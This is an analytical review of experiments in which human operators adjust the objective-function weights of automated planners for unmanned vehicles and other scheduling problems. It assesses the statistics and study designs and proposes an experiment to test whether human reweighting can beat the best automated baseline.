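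The standard mission had no changing priorities, so the difference, if it is real, is not a response to them. The single-goal group also didn't search much more of the map. The fixed group improved the most between missions, from 72 to 90 percent, while the other two groups gained only 4 or 5 points. Its operators can't have done this by changing the weights. Clare suggests that the changing orders gave operators more specific goals and reminded them of those goals more often, or that the two missions differed in difficulty despite efforts to match them. The targets were in different places, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

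### Different terms as well as different weights

The fixed group's planner differed from the other groups' planner in its objective function as well as in having fixed weights. It used the simulator's original function, which rewarded schedules for including more tasks, counted high-priority tasks more heavily and penalised the time that vehicles took to reach them. The other groups' planner scored schedules on the five goals, so it could optimise directly for coverage and fuel efficiency, which had no separate terms in the original function.

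Any difference between the fixed group and the others could therefore come from the new terms or from the operators' choices. Since no group clearly won, the two effects might also have cancelled out. A cleaner experiment would have given the fixed group the five-goal formula with every weight locked.

Clare also questions whether the comparison was fair. The orders changed during the mission, and a fixed objective function can't respond to such changes, so the fixed group was at a disadvantage from the start. This makes the similar overall scores more surprising and counts against the prediction that operator control would help.

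Operators in the fixed group could still create search tasks, reject schedules and try to force a task into the plan. The experiment therefore compared operators who had several ways to steer the vehicles with operators who could also change the weights. It had no group in which the planner worked alone or changed its own weights to follow the orders.

The outcome measures may also have hidden some of the benefit. For example, they did not count fuel saved between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, although the orders made this the second priority. The researchers also promised a $100 gift card to the participant with the best mission performance, which gave everyone a reason to pursue the four measures even when the orders set other priorities.

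### A faster start and three broken rules

Human-set weights showed their clearest advantage at the start of the changing mission, when the orders were to search for new targets. In the first five minutes, the single-goal group found an average of 7.0 of the ten targets, compared with 5.9 for the multiple-goal group and 5.8 for the fixed group (p = 0.02).

Clare and colleagues suggest that choosing one goal aligned the planner with the orders, so every schedule it proposed concentrated on the search. If so, the single-goal group should have covered more area, because the orders were to cover as much as possible, but the groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered during those five minutes. The single-goal group may have searched better places, or the difference may be due to chance.

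Members of the multiple-goal group could also have selected coverage alone. If that setting explains the faster start, some of them presumably kept other goals switched on, which would mean that having fewer choices helped people follow a simple order. The head start had disappeared by the end of the mission, when the groups had found 89 to 91 percent of the targets.

Clare also calculated a score for how quickly each group found targets over the whole 20 minutes. The single-goal group did better than the fixed group (p = 0.011), while the multiple-goal group did not differ significantly from either. If each missed target counts as 20 minutes, the averages for the standard mission imply that the fixed group took roughly nine minutes to find a target and the single-goal group roughly seven and a half.

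The single-goal group was also the only one to break the rules of engagement. Three of its ten members destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes of the changing mission, when the orders prohibited it. To do so, they had to make destruction the current goal and then approve the launch. The fixed group received unwanted requests to attack throughout this period but never approved one.

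Three people are too few to settle whether the controls caused the violations. If the three violations had been distributed at random among the 30 participants, all three would have been in the same group about 9 percent of the time. The controls could plausibly have contributed, however, because single-goal operators changed the objective function far more often, and each change was another chance to select the wrong goal. Clare mentions this possibility along with inexperience, insufficient training and poor design.

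In a real mission, the harm from firing on a target without permission could outweigh the benefit of finding any number of targets early. None of the four measures of overall performance penalised firing without permission, and an early attack added to the count of hostile targets destroyed.

### Twenty-eight changes in twenty minutes

Single-goal operators changed the objective function 28.3 times per mission, or about once every 42 seconds, compared with 12.4 times for multiple-goal operators. They changed it at least once on 67 percent of their visits to the planning screen, compared with 36 percent for multiple-goal operators.

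The design of the controls probably caused much of this activity. An operator who wanted vehicles to track targets and also destroy hostile ones could select both goals once in the multiple-goal version, but had to alternate between them in the single-goal version. Four of the ten single-goal operators complained in writing about this restriction. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of how often people want different weights.

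Clare also used a regression to relate the changes people made to the area they covered. Each additional change during a mission predicted 1.2 percentage points more coverage, but in the same regression, each additional change per visit to the planning screen predicted 38 points less.

The two effects largely cancel out. The averages imply that operators visited the planning screen about 30 times per mission, so making one more change on every visit would mean 30 more changes. The first effect would add 36 points to predicted coverage, and the second would subtract 38. An operator who visited the screen more often but made the usual number of changes per visit would gain a little predicted coverage with each extra visit. The regression therefore links better coverage to frequent replanning but provides no evidence that frequent reweighting helps. The sample was small, and the regression can't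 establish causation.

### Awareness, workload and confidence

The multiple-goal group did better on several measures besides mission performance. The table gives the averages for the changing mission.

| Measure | Fixed | Single-goal | Multiple-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Time to answer the first question | 21.8 s | 8.9 s | 8.8 s |
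| Time to answer the second question | 11.5 s | 10.2 s | 6.2 s |
| Share of the mission spent busy | 45% | 46% | 41% |
| Own performance, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Confidence, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The first two rows measure situational awareness, meaning how well operators knew what was going on. Clare suggests that people who can choose goals have a reason to keep track of the mission, because they need to match the goals to it. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each operator answered two questions in the changing mission, so the gap between 70 and 95 percent is the difference between 14 and 19 correct answers out of 20. Across both missions, the multiple-goal group was significantly more accurate than the fixed group (p = 0.013) but not quite significantly more accurate than the single-goal group (p = 0.057). (The journal article attaches these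 two figures to the opposite comparisons, but the averages fit the thesis.)

The software fault may have affected the second row, since the fixed group's button for refusing an attack could undo a correct label. But the fault can't explain the whole gap, because the fixed group also did worse in the standard mission, where operators had no reason to refuse attacks. In that mission, the fixed group correctly relabelled 40 percent of unknown targets, compared with 63 and 65 percent for the other groups.

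The response times measure spare mental capacity, on the assumption that busier operators take longer to answer a message. By that measure, the fixed group was the most heavily loaded about four minutes into the changing mission. But at that point its planner was also prompting operators to approve prohibited attacks, and handling those prompts may have delayed their replies. Later in the mission, only the multiple-goal group was significantly faster than the fixed group. Response times did not differ significantly in the standard mission.

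Other measures of workload, including the share of the mission operators spent busy and their own workload ratings, did not differ significantly between the groups. Clare had predicted that control over the weights would shorten replanning, but it had no significant effect on replanning time. This result is relevant to designers who worry that another set of controls would overload an operator.

The strongest result was that the multiple-goal group rated its own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups rated theirs, although overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Its members may have noticed real advantages that the mission scores left out, such as better awareness. They may also have felt more capable because they had more control. If so, operators' confidence may be poor evidence that a system works. The groups were about equally satisfied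 with the planner's schedules, so the higher ratings seem to reflect how people felt about themselves more than how they felt about the plans.

Clare ran about 36 statistical tests. Even if the controls had no effect, about two of those tests would have been significant at the usual 5 percent level. When Clare applied a strict correction, which required p-values below 0.0014, the differences in awareness and early target finding were no longer significant. The multiple-goal group's higher self-ratings compared with the fixed group remained significant, as did the larger number of changes in the single-goal group. The result for response time to the first question was close to the threshold, with a p-value of about 0.0012. Such a strict correction can also reject real effects, so the awareness results are worth testing in a larger experiment.

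Just over half of the participants wrote that they wanted to assign particular vehicles to particular tasks, which none of the three versions allowed. Three of the 20 people who could set priorities said that the planner seemed to favour some goals over others even when all had the same weight. They may have been right, if the goals' scores varied over different ranges.

### Two readings of Forest's result

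Forest and colleagues gave six participants two measures of plan quality in their instructions, target value and mission time. The participants' plans did best on those measures when they couldn't change the objective function. According to Clare and colleagues, other interfaces let the participants weight those two factors along with risk, distance and the share of available missiles used.

Participants may have optimised badly, perhaps because they misjudged what the sliders did or settled for a mediocre plan when each new search was slow. Or they may have pursued goals the score left out. Suppose one plan hits targets worth 100 points in 60 minutes, with a one-in-five chance of losing an aircraft. Another hits targets worth 90 points in 65 minutes, with a one-in-twenty chance. The first plan is better on both value and time, but a participant who cares about the aircraft could sensibly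 choose the second.

Scoring plans on value and time made it hard for participants with sliders to outscore the fixed interface. If a planner already finds the best possible plan for those two measures, changing its weights can't improve the score. So if the fixed weights suited the instructions, participants with sliders could at best have tied, and they would have scored lower whenever their concern about risk changed the plan. Clare and colleagues do not report the fixed weights. If the planner's search was imperfect, participants could have guided it to a better plan, but the scores give no sign that they did.

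Participants' comments afterwards about their own risk tolerances support the second reading. However, people can invent reasons for a choice after making it, and with six participants, one or two unusual people could have decided the result.

A follow-up could separate the two readings. Researchers could first check whether another available plan was at least as good as the chosen one on all five factors and better on at least one. If so, the participant made a mistake by almost anyone's standards. A participant who misread the sliders might still choose a plan that passes this test, so the researchers would also need to show participants their chosen plan beside the fixed interface's plan, without labels, and ask which they preferred. Those who picked the fixed interface's plan would have used the sliders badly.

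People sometimes depart from a planner's rules for reasons they can defend. *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems* describes an experiment in which 16 operators planned drone deliveries that could not satisfy every constraint. In a search-and-rescue mission, they prioritised getting medical supplies to or near as many people as possible, even if that meant sacrificing drones. They also relaxed the depot constraint. These operators relaxed constraints instead of changing weights, but they too were acting on values that the algorithm did not consider on its own. That makes the second reading of Forest's result more believable, though it doesn't rule out the first.

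A commander might object even if the second reading is right, because an operator who adds, without saying so, a personal risk tolerance to a mission about value and time may be failing to carry out instructions rather than showing good judgement. Neither the score nor a planner that accepts whatever weights it receives can distinguish between the two.

Forest's participants gave the highest ratings to the interface that gave them the most control over the objective function. They found adjusting the weights intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more. As in the 2012 experiment, control made people feel better about the work without improving their scores. Part of this account comes from a thesis by Thomer (2007), *Trust-based design of human-guided algorithms*, whose own main result was more positive. Its participants planned military aircraft routes with a system Thomer designed to help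 users judge how far to trust it. The design significantly affected trust and the algorithm's performance, and in some cases the quality of the final plans. But it combined displays with ways of steering the algorithm, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights.

### Missiles, lunar routes and real flights

In another experiment, Bruni and Cummings had people assign Tomahawk missiles to missions or targets. Clare describes one interface that let users choose and rank the criteria that mattered to them. The system converted the ranking into weights, searched for a solution and let the user adjust it by hand. Users of this interface did not perform significantly better or worse than those who planned more manually, but they needed significantly fewer steps.

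This is better evidence for using a planner than for letting people set its weights. The experiment compared the planner with more manual planning, so it can't show whether a planner with fixed weights would have saved as many steps. The participants also worked in an unchanging situation and did not have to decide within seconds. The search method could get stuck on a plan that was better than similar plans but worse than some less similar ones, so a disappointing plan did not necessarily mean that the user had ranked the criteria badly.

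Marquez built a planning aid for routes across the Moon and concluded that users should be able to change its cost function and see how the route changes. She based this recommendation on experience with the aid, which lacked that feature. The recommendation helped motivate Clare's experiment, but it does not show that people would choose better routes if they could change the costs.

Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012), in *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, analyse how operators worked with scheduling algorithms in two experiments and describe the effects of changing the objective function during a mission. They also report outdoor flight tests with real vehicles, from which they learned how vehicle failures and uncertain conditions affect the system. The simulation had assumed sensors that never missed a target or raised a false alarm. Real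 equipment gives an operator more reasons to intervene, but a failed vehicle may require a new schedule and not new weights.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2012 experiment in 2025 or 2026. A useful replication would give every group the same five-goal formula and recruit far more than ten people per group. It would also need a refusal button that doesn't change the target's label.

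## Whether human adjustment can exceed autonomous optimisation

Clare and colleagues ended their 2012 article with two possible explanations for what operators do when they change a planner's weights. Operators may set the weights better than the designers did, or their adjustments may take the system beyond the level it could reach on its own. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it found no significant difference in overall mission performance, which left little gain to explain, and because no group used a planner running on the best weights available. The two explanations also don't cover the possibility that an operator could beat every fixed set of weights and still do worse than a simple program that changes them.

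### Dividing up the gain

Let C be the average score with coded weights, F the score with the best fixed weights, and H the score with human-set weights. The human gain over the coded weights then has two parts:

H − C = (F − C) + (H − F)

The first part, F − C, is the gap between the score from the designers' weights and the best score that weights fixed in advance could have achieved. The remainder, H − F, is what people add beyond the best fixed weights. For human adjustment to exceed autonomous optimisation, H must also be higher than A, the score of the best automatic rule for switching weights. The table gives an invented example.

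| Source of the weights | Average score | Gain over coded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coded by designers (C) | 60 | 0 |
| Best fixed weights (F) | 70 | 10 |
| Set by operators (H) | 72 | 12 |
| Best automatic switching rule (A) | 75 | 15 |

The operators gain 12 points, but a search over fixed weights could have gained 10 of those points without them. The other 2 come from varying the weights over time, which gains the switching rule 5 points. The operators are 3 points short of the rule, so they haven't exceeded what the system could do autonomously.

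Beating fixed weights can take very little insight, and sometimes switching them on a timer is enough. Suppose a surveillance mission is scored by whichever is lower, average coverage or average tracking. Under a weighted sum, fixed weights select either plan A (0.9 on coverage and 0.2 on tracking) or plan C (0.2 and 0.9), so the mission scores 0.2. If switching doesn't lower performance and the scores average out over time, an operator who favours coverage for the first half and tracking for the second averages 0.55 on both. That beats every fixed setting, and even beats plan B, which scores 0.5 on both goals and which no weights can select.

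Nobody can test every possible rule, so in practice A is the score of the best rule anyone has tried. Any claim that people have exceeded autonomous optimisation is therefore always provisional, because a better algorithm could overturn it.

### Why nobody can beat an exact planner

In one case, no experiment is needed. Suppose the planner's objective function is the outcome measure M itself, and the planner always finds the best plan. If X is the set of available plans and x* is the planner's choice, then

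M(x*) ≥ M(x) for every plan x in X

When an operator sets new weights w, the planner returns another plan, x(w). That plan is also in X, so M(x(w)) can't be higher than M(x*), and the operator can at best match the planner's score.

The argument also covers missions with uncertain outcomes. Here M(x) is the average result of a plan, given the information available to the planner, and a plan can specify how to respond to new information. An operator with the same information may beat the planner on one lucky mission, but not on average. Changing the weights mid-mission doesn't help either, because an exact planner has already compared every sequence of actions that the change could produce.

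The proof that human adjustment cannot exceed autonomous optimisation assumes that the planner searches exactly and optimises the outcome measure, and that the human and the planner have the same information and the same set of available plans. An operator who lets the drones fly lower than the rules allowed, for example, has changed the set of available plans. Human adjustment can improve the result when any of these assumptions fails.

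Most real planners are approximate, because exact optimisation would take too long. Suppose a drone's planner looks only ten minutes ahead. A nearby strip of unsearched land offers 5 square kilometres in the next ten minutes and nothing afterwards. Open country further away takes ten minutes to reach, then offers 15 square kilometres in the following ten. The planner chooses the nearby strip, so the drone has searched 5 square kilometres after twenty minutes. If an operator adds a reward for moving away from the base, the drone searches 15, even though the new objective function describes what people want less accurately. A planner that looked twenty minutes ahead would also achieve 15, without the added reward.

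People may also have information that the planner lacks. If a fishing crew radios the operator about a suspicious boat in the south, the operator can shift the search there. But the benefit comes from the report, and it would be just as large if the operator could enter the report into the planner.

The third possibility is that the planner isn't optimising the outcome measure. Clare and colleagues counted the targets found, but the planner their operators could reweight had no term for them. If operators find more targets by raising the weight on coverage, designers could add the missing term. They can't do that when the outcome measure exists only in someone's head, as it may have for the participants in Forest and colleagues' experiment who applied their own tolerance for risk.

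### Operators against an obedient operator

Cummings and colleagues came closest to a direct test. In an earlier version of the simulator, with the same kinds of vehicle, they compared people who guided the planner with a person who always did what it proposed.

A known weakness of the planner was that it could search the surrounding area thoroughly while leaving a distant part of the map untouched. Each vehicle planned its search path only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. Operators could create search tasks in places they thought the planner was neglecting, and the vehicles would then divide those tasks among themselves. Operators could also ask for changes to a proposed schedule, but they couldn't change any weights.

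Thirty-one people each completed three ten-minute missions. A button prompted them to look at a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. For the comparison, one operator ran 27 missions, nine at each interval, accepting every schedule and never adding a search task unless instructed to. This operator still had to identify targets and approve missile launches, since the planner couldn't do either.

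| Measure | Guided missions compared with obedient ones |
|---|---|
| Area covered | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that vehicles tracked targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No difference (p = 0.97) |

People helped with searching, where the planner was short-sighted, but made no difference where it was already doing well, which fits the argument about exact planners. Vehicles tracked known targets 79 to 99 percent of the time without guidance. Attacking a hostile target mostly meant following rules, with the armed aircraft shadowing the target until somebody gave permission to fire.

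The gain in targets found is more impressive than the gain in area because it appeared at every interval. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people were good at judging when to search a place again, as well as where to search next. The targets moved, so an area that was empty five minutes earlier might no longer be empty. The planner kept a map of where undiscovered targets were likely to be and updated it over time, but it could use that map only for the next few waypoints.

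### How good was the baseline?

The 30 and 50 percent figures come from only the nine of 31 participants who followed the instruction to look at new schedules when prompted. The other 22 ignored the prompts at least some of the time, and Cummings and colleagues left them out because the nine had performed significantly better. The figures therefore show what cooperative operators can achieve, and a system whose average user resembled the other 22 would gain less.

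The same obedient operator served in all 27 baseline missions, but another obedient person would probably have produced much the same results. The job required no judgement about schedules, and the operator usually responded within half a second.

A more serious problem is that the researchers never showed that the planner was performing at its best. It could produce a new schedule about every ten seconds, but they held each schedule back until the next prompt so that every participant would see schedules at the same rate. The unaided planner's coverage rose as the interval between prompts lengthened, and at 120 seconds it covered about as much as the guided missions. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because vehicles search when they have no other task, and less frequent replanning gave them more time to do so. They acknowledge that another interval might have suited the planner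 better. Part of the 30 percent gain may therefore have come from operators compensating for an interval that suited the planner badly.

Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, reports that the same search process improves with either human help or a centralised algorithm that searches globally, because both extend how far ahead the system effectively plans. A better algorithm could therefore have removed some of the short-sightedness that people corrected.

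### One unaided mission

Clare's thesis also includes a baseline for the weight-adjustment experiment, a single 20-minute mission in which an obedient operator covered 56.2 percent of the map. Coverage averaged 61.7 percent across all 60 missions in the experiment and 76.6 percent in a group of 11 high-scoring missions.

The average includes operators who had no control over the weights and could only create search tasks and edit schedules. They averaged about 60 percent, about 4 points above the obedient-operator baseline. Operators who could change the weights averaged about 62.5 percent, or 6 points above the baseline, so those without that control achieved more than half of the same advantage. However, the baseline comes from a single mission, and another might have scored several points higher or lower.

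Clare split each result into a contribution from the planner and one from the person. The simulator divides the map into 4,150 cells, and in the model the system searches new cells at the rate

rate = (a + h) × share of cells not yet searched

Here a is the planner's own search speed and h is "human value added", both in cells per second. The last term slows the search down as fresh ground runs out. If h stays constant, the share of the map covered after t seconds is

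1 − exp(−(a + h) × t / 4,150)

Clare estimated a, the planner's contribution, at 2.9 cells per second from the obedient mission. By this formula, the average operator in the weight-adjustment experiment added about 0.4 cells per second, and operators in the 11 high-scoring missions added about 2.1. In a later experiment with 48 people, the best mission covered 85 percent of the map, which implies that the operator's contribution, h, was about 3.7, more than the planner's. But h was negative in 16 of that experiment's 96 missions, because they covered less of the map than the obedient operator had.

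These estimates can't answer the question that Clare and colleagues left open, because h is defined as whatever the unaided planner didn't achieve. A planner that searched 5.0 cells per second would cover about 76 percent of the map without help. The "human value added" in the high-scoring missions would fall almost to zero, even though the people in them had done the same things.

The thesis contains a hint about which human actions mattered. Clare found that in the high-scoring missions, operators asked for new schedules more often, spent less time on each and created more search tasks than in 26 low-scoring missions. How often operators changed the objective function did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is only weak evidence against reweighting as the source of good coverage, because a third of the operators had no weights to change. When Clare instead grouped the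 missions by targets found, no behaviour differed significantly.

Operators in the high-scoring missions were also less satisfied with the planner's schedules. In the 48-person experiment, Clare tried to produce this scepticism by giving some participants critical comments from earlier users and others favourable ones. Among frequent video game players, those who had read the criticism covered 10 percent more of the map than those who had read the praise. Across all participants, there was no significant difference in coverage, so the result for gamers needs repeating. The scepticism may also have led to mistakes that a measure of area covered doesn't capture. Operators destroyed a target by mistake or against orders in 14 missions, and 11 of those missions were run by people who had read the critical comments.

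### Strategies in plain language

In the surveillance experiments, it is hard to tell how far the planner was from the best possible plan, but published planning problems make this easier. In *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah used six problems from the International Planning Competition, a contest for automated planners. Three involved flying passengers between cities, and three involved pointing satellites at objects in space. In each set, the goal of the simplest problem was to use the fewest actions, another problem added quantities such as fuel, and the third added actions that take time and can overlap.

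Thirty-six people, mostly students, each worked on two problems for 30 minutes. They saw a map instead of the planner's code, wrote down a strategy and then produced a plan. Their strategies included using a single aircraft as much as possible and having every passenger meet in the same city.

Two experimenters translated 53 of the 72 strategies into PDDL 3.0 as soft preferences, with penalties for departing from them. The other 19 were not clear enough to translate. The penalties for each strategy totalled 20 percent of the problem's estimated cost. Kim and colleagues ignored the penalties when they compared the finished plans, so they judged every plan in the table on the original cost, where lower is better.

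| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with strategies | People's own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, fewest actions | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Flights, with quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
| Flights, with timing | 806 | 707 | 656 |
| Satellites, fewest actions | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, with quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
| Satellites, with timing | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

Strategies cut the cost by roughly 10 to 16 percent on the four problems with quantities or timing, and all four improvements were statistically significant. They made no significant difference on the two simplest problems. On the simpler satellite problem, the planner alone had already found the best possible plan, so no strategy could improve on it, as the argument about exact planners predicts. Four of the ten strategies led to an equally good plan, and the other six made it worse.

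This is the clearest evidence that changing a planner's objective function can improve its results as measured by the original objective. The participants' strategies directed an approximate search towards better plans, much as the reward for moving away from base did for the short-sighted drone. They didn't show that meeting in one city was the actual goal of the problem. Thirteen of the 53 strategies also added a term to the cost formula itself, such as the number of flights or refuelling stops, with a weight of 1.

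Kim and colleagues varied the penalties from 1 to 50 percent of the estimated cost and found the plans robust to the change. The participants contributed the idea for a new term, and almost any weight on it would have worked. An operator who can only move sliders for goals that the designers chose cannot add such a term.

More computing time didn't close the gap. Kim and colleagues gave the planner 30 minutes for each problem and reported consistent results with 60 and 120. But the study used general-purpose planners, which handle any problem written in the planning language. It didn't compare them with software specialised for routing aircraft, or with a program that invents and tests strategies. A strategy such as "use one aircraft" is easy to code once somebody has thought of it, and a designer could then apply it to every similar problem. The experiment shows that people improved on a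 particular planner, but it doesn't estimate how well the best automated method could have done.

The translation also needed people who knew the planning language. It took them about three minutes per strategy, on top of the six or so that participants spent thinking of one. That is fast enough for a problem that a planner can work on for half an hour, but too slow for an operator in the middle of a surveillance mission.

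### Guided search and a retracted discovery

Researchers had combined people with approximate searches long before this. In *Human-guided search* (2010), Klau, Lesh, Marks and Mitzenmacher described systems that let a person edit a solution, choose which parts the algorithm may change, and stop or restart the search. These algorithms improve a solution through small changes, and can get stuck when every small change makes it worse. A person may see that two delivery routes cross and tell the algorithm to work on those two. Cummings and colleagues cite this work as finding similar results to their own in other scheduling problems. According to Clare and colleagues, vehicle-routing experiments by Scott and others also found better results when operators intervened, although some people worked with the algorithm much more successfully than others.

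A finding that people outperform an optimiser can depend on the algorithm chosen for comparison, as research on the physics game Quantum Moves shows. Players used a beam of light to move a simulated atom to a target quickly without disturbing it. In 2016, Sørensen and colleagues reported in *Nature* that players had found solutions where purely numerical optimisation had failed. In 2018, the physicist Dries Sels reported that stochastic gradient ascent, a basic method that makes small random changes and keeps those that improve the score, outperformed the players. Sørensen and colleagues retracted their paper in 2020.

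The claim that the players had surpassed the computer required a strong computer baseline, although the players may well have had good intuitions about how to move the atom. The obedient-operator experiment also lacks such a baseline, since nobody has tested the operators against a planner with a longer horizon and a well-chosen replanning interval on the same missions.

### Better than the planner, worse than the person

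A person and planner combined can outperform the planner alone but do worse than the person alone, as happened in Kim and colleagues' study. On the flight problem with quantities, people's own plans cost 57 percent less than the planner's, but giving the planner their strategies achieved less than a quarter of that reduction. On all six problems, the combined plans had a higher average cost than the better of the planner and the people working alone.

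Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made this stricter comparison in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI system, and to lose when the AI system was better. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something.

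The AI systems in these studies are now outdated, and few of the studies resemble an operator adjusting a planner. Still, their finding about relative skill suggests that an operator who improves a weak planner may make a strong one worse, so a gain measured with one planner may not carry over to its replacement.

### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would run the same planner with the four sets of weights from the invented example: coded, best fixed, automatically switched and human-set. Every version would use the same list of goals, so that no version had the advantage of an extra term. The designers, the operators and the people who build the switching rule would know the outcome measure in advance.

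The researchers would divide the missions into a practice set and a test set. One program would use the practice missions to find the best fixed weights. Another would use the same missions to learn a switching rule, which could be as simple as a table that matches each type of order to a set of weights. Operators would also train on the practice missions. The researchers would then lock the fixed weights and the switching rule, and compare all three approaches on the unseen test missions. Choosing the best fixed weights after seeing the test results would give them an unfair advantage, because they would be fitted to chance features of those missions.

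Equal information is harder to arrange. If operators receive a message that the priority is now tracking, the switching rule has to receive it too, in a form it can use. Computing time also has to match, including the planner runs that operators use to preview their changes. In the automated missions, an obedient operator would identify targets and approve launches, as in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues. Operators could not create search tasks or edit schedules during the test, because any gain from those controls would look like a gain from the weights.

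If operators did no better than the best fixed weights, any advantage over the coded weights would come from correcting the designers' choices. If they beat the best fixed weights but not the switching rule, changing the weights would be worthwhile, but a program could do it. The results would support the second explanation only if operators beat the switching rule, and even then only relative to the rules the researchers had tried.

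The human group would need to be much larger than any so far. The confidence interval for coverage in the 2012 experiment implies that operators' scores varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a 3-point difference between operators and the switching rule four times in five would take about 95 operators with one mission each. (This assumes that the researchers repeat the automated missions often enough to know their average precisely.)

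If operators beat the switching rule, researchers could use further runs to find out why. They could give the planner a longer horizon and see whether the advantage shrank, which would mean that people had been compensating for an approximate search. They could send some messages only to operators to measure the value of private information. They could also record an operator's weights and replay them in a similar mission without an operator. If the replay scored as well as the operator had, the operator had found a good schedule of weights, which a designer could copy. If it scored much worse, the timing of the changes had depended on something the operator noticed during the mission.

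Nobody seems to have run this experiment on the surveillance planner. Clare and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they would use Monte Carlo methods, which run a simulation many times with random variations, to explore different objective functions and weights. Clare's 2013 thesis instead uses these methods to represent differences between operators, such as how much they trust the planner. Its human experiment varied what participants read about the planner, the performance target on their screen and the delay before they saw their results. The obedient mission provides one unaided score, but the thesis doesn't compare operators with the best fixed weights or with an automatic switching rule.
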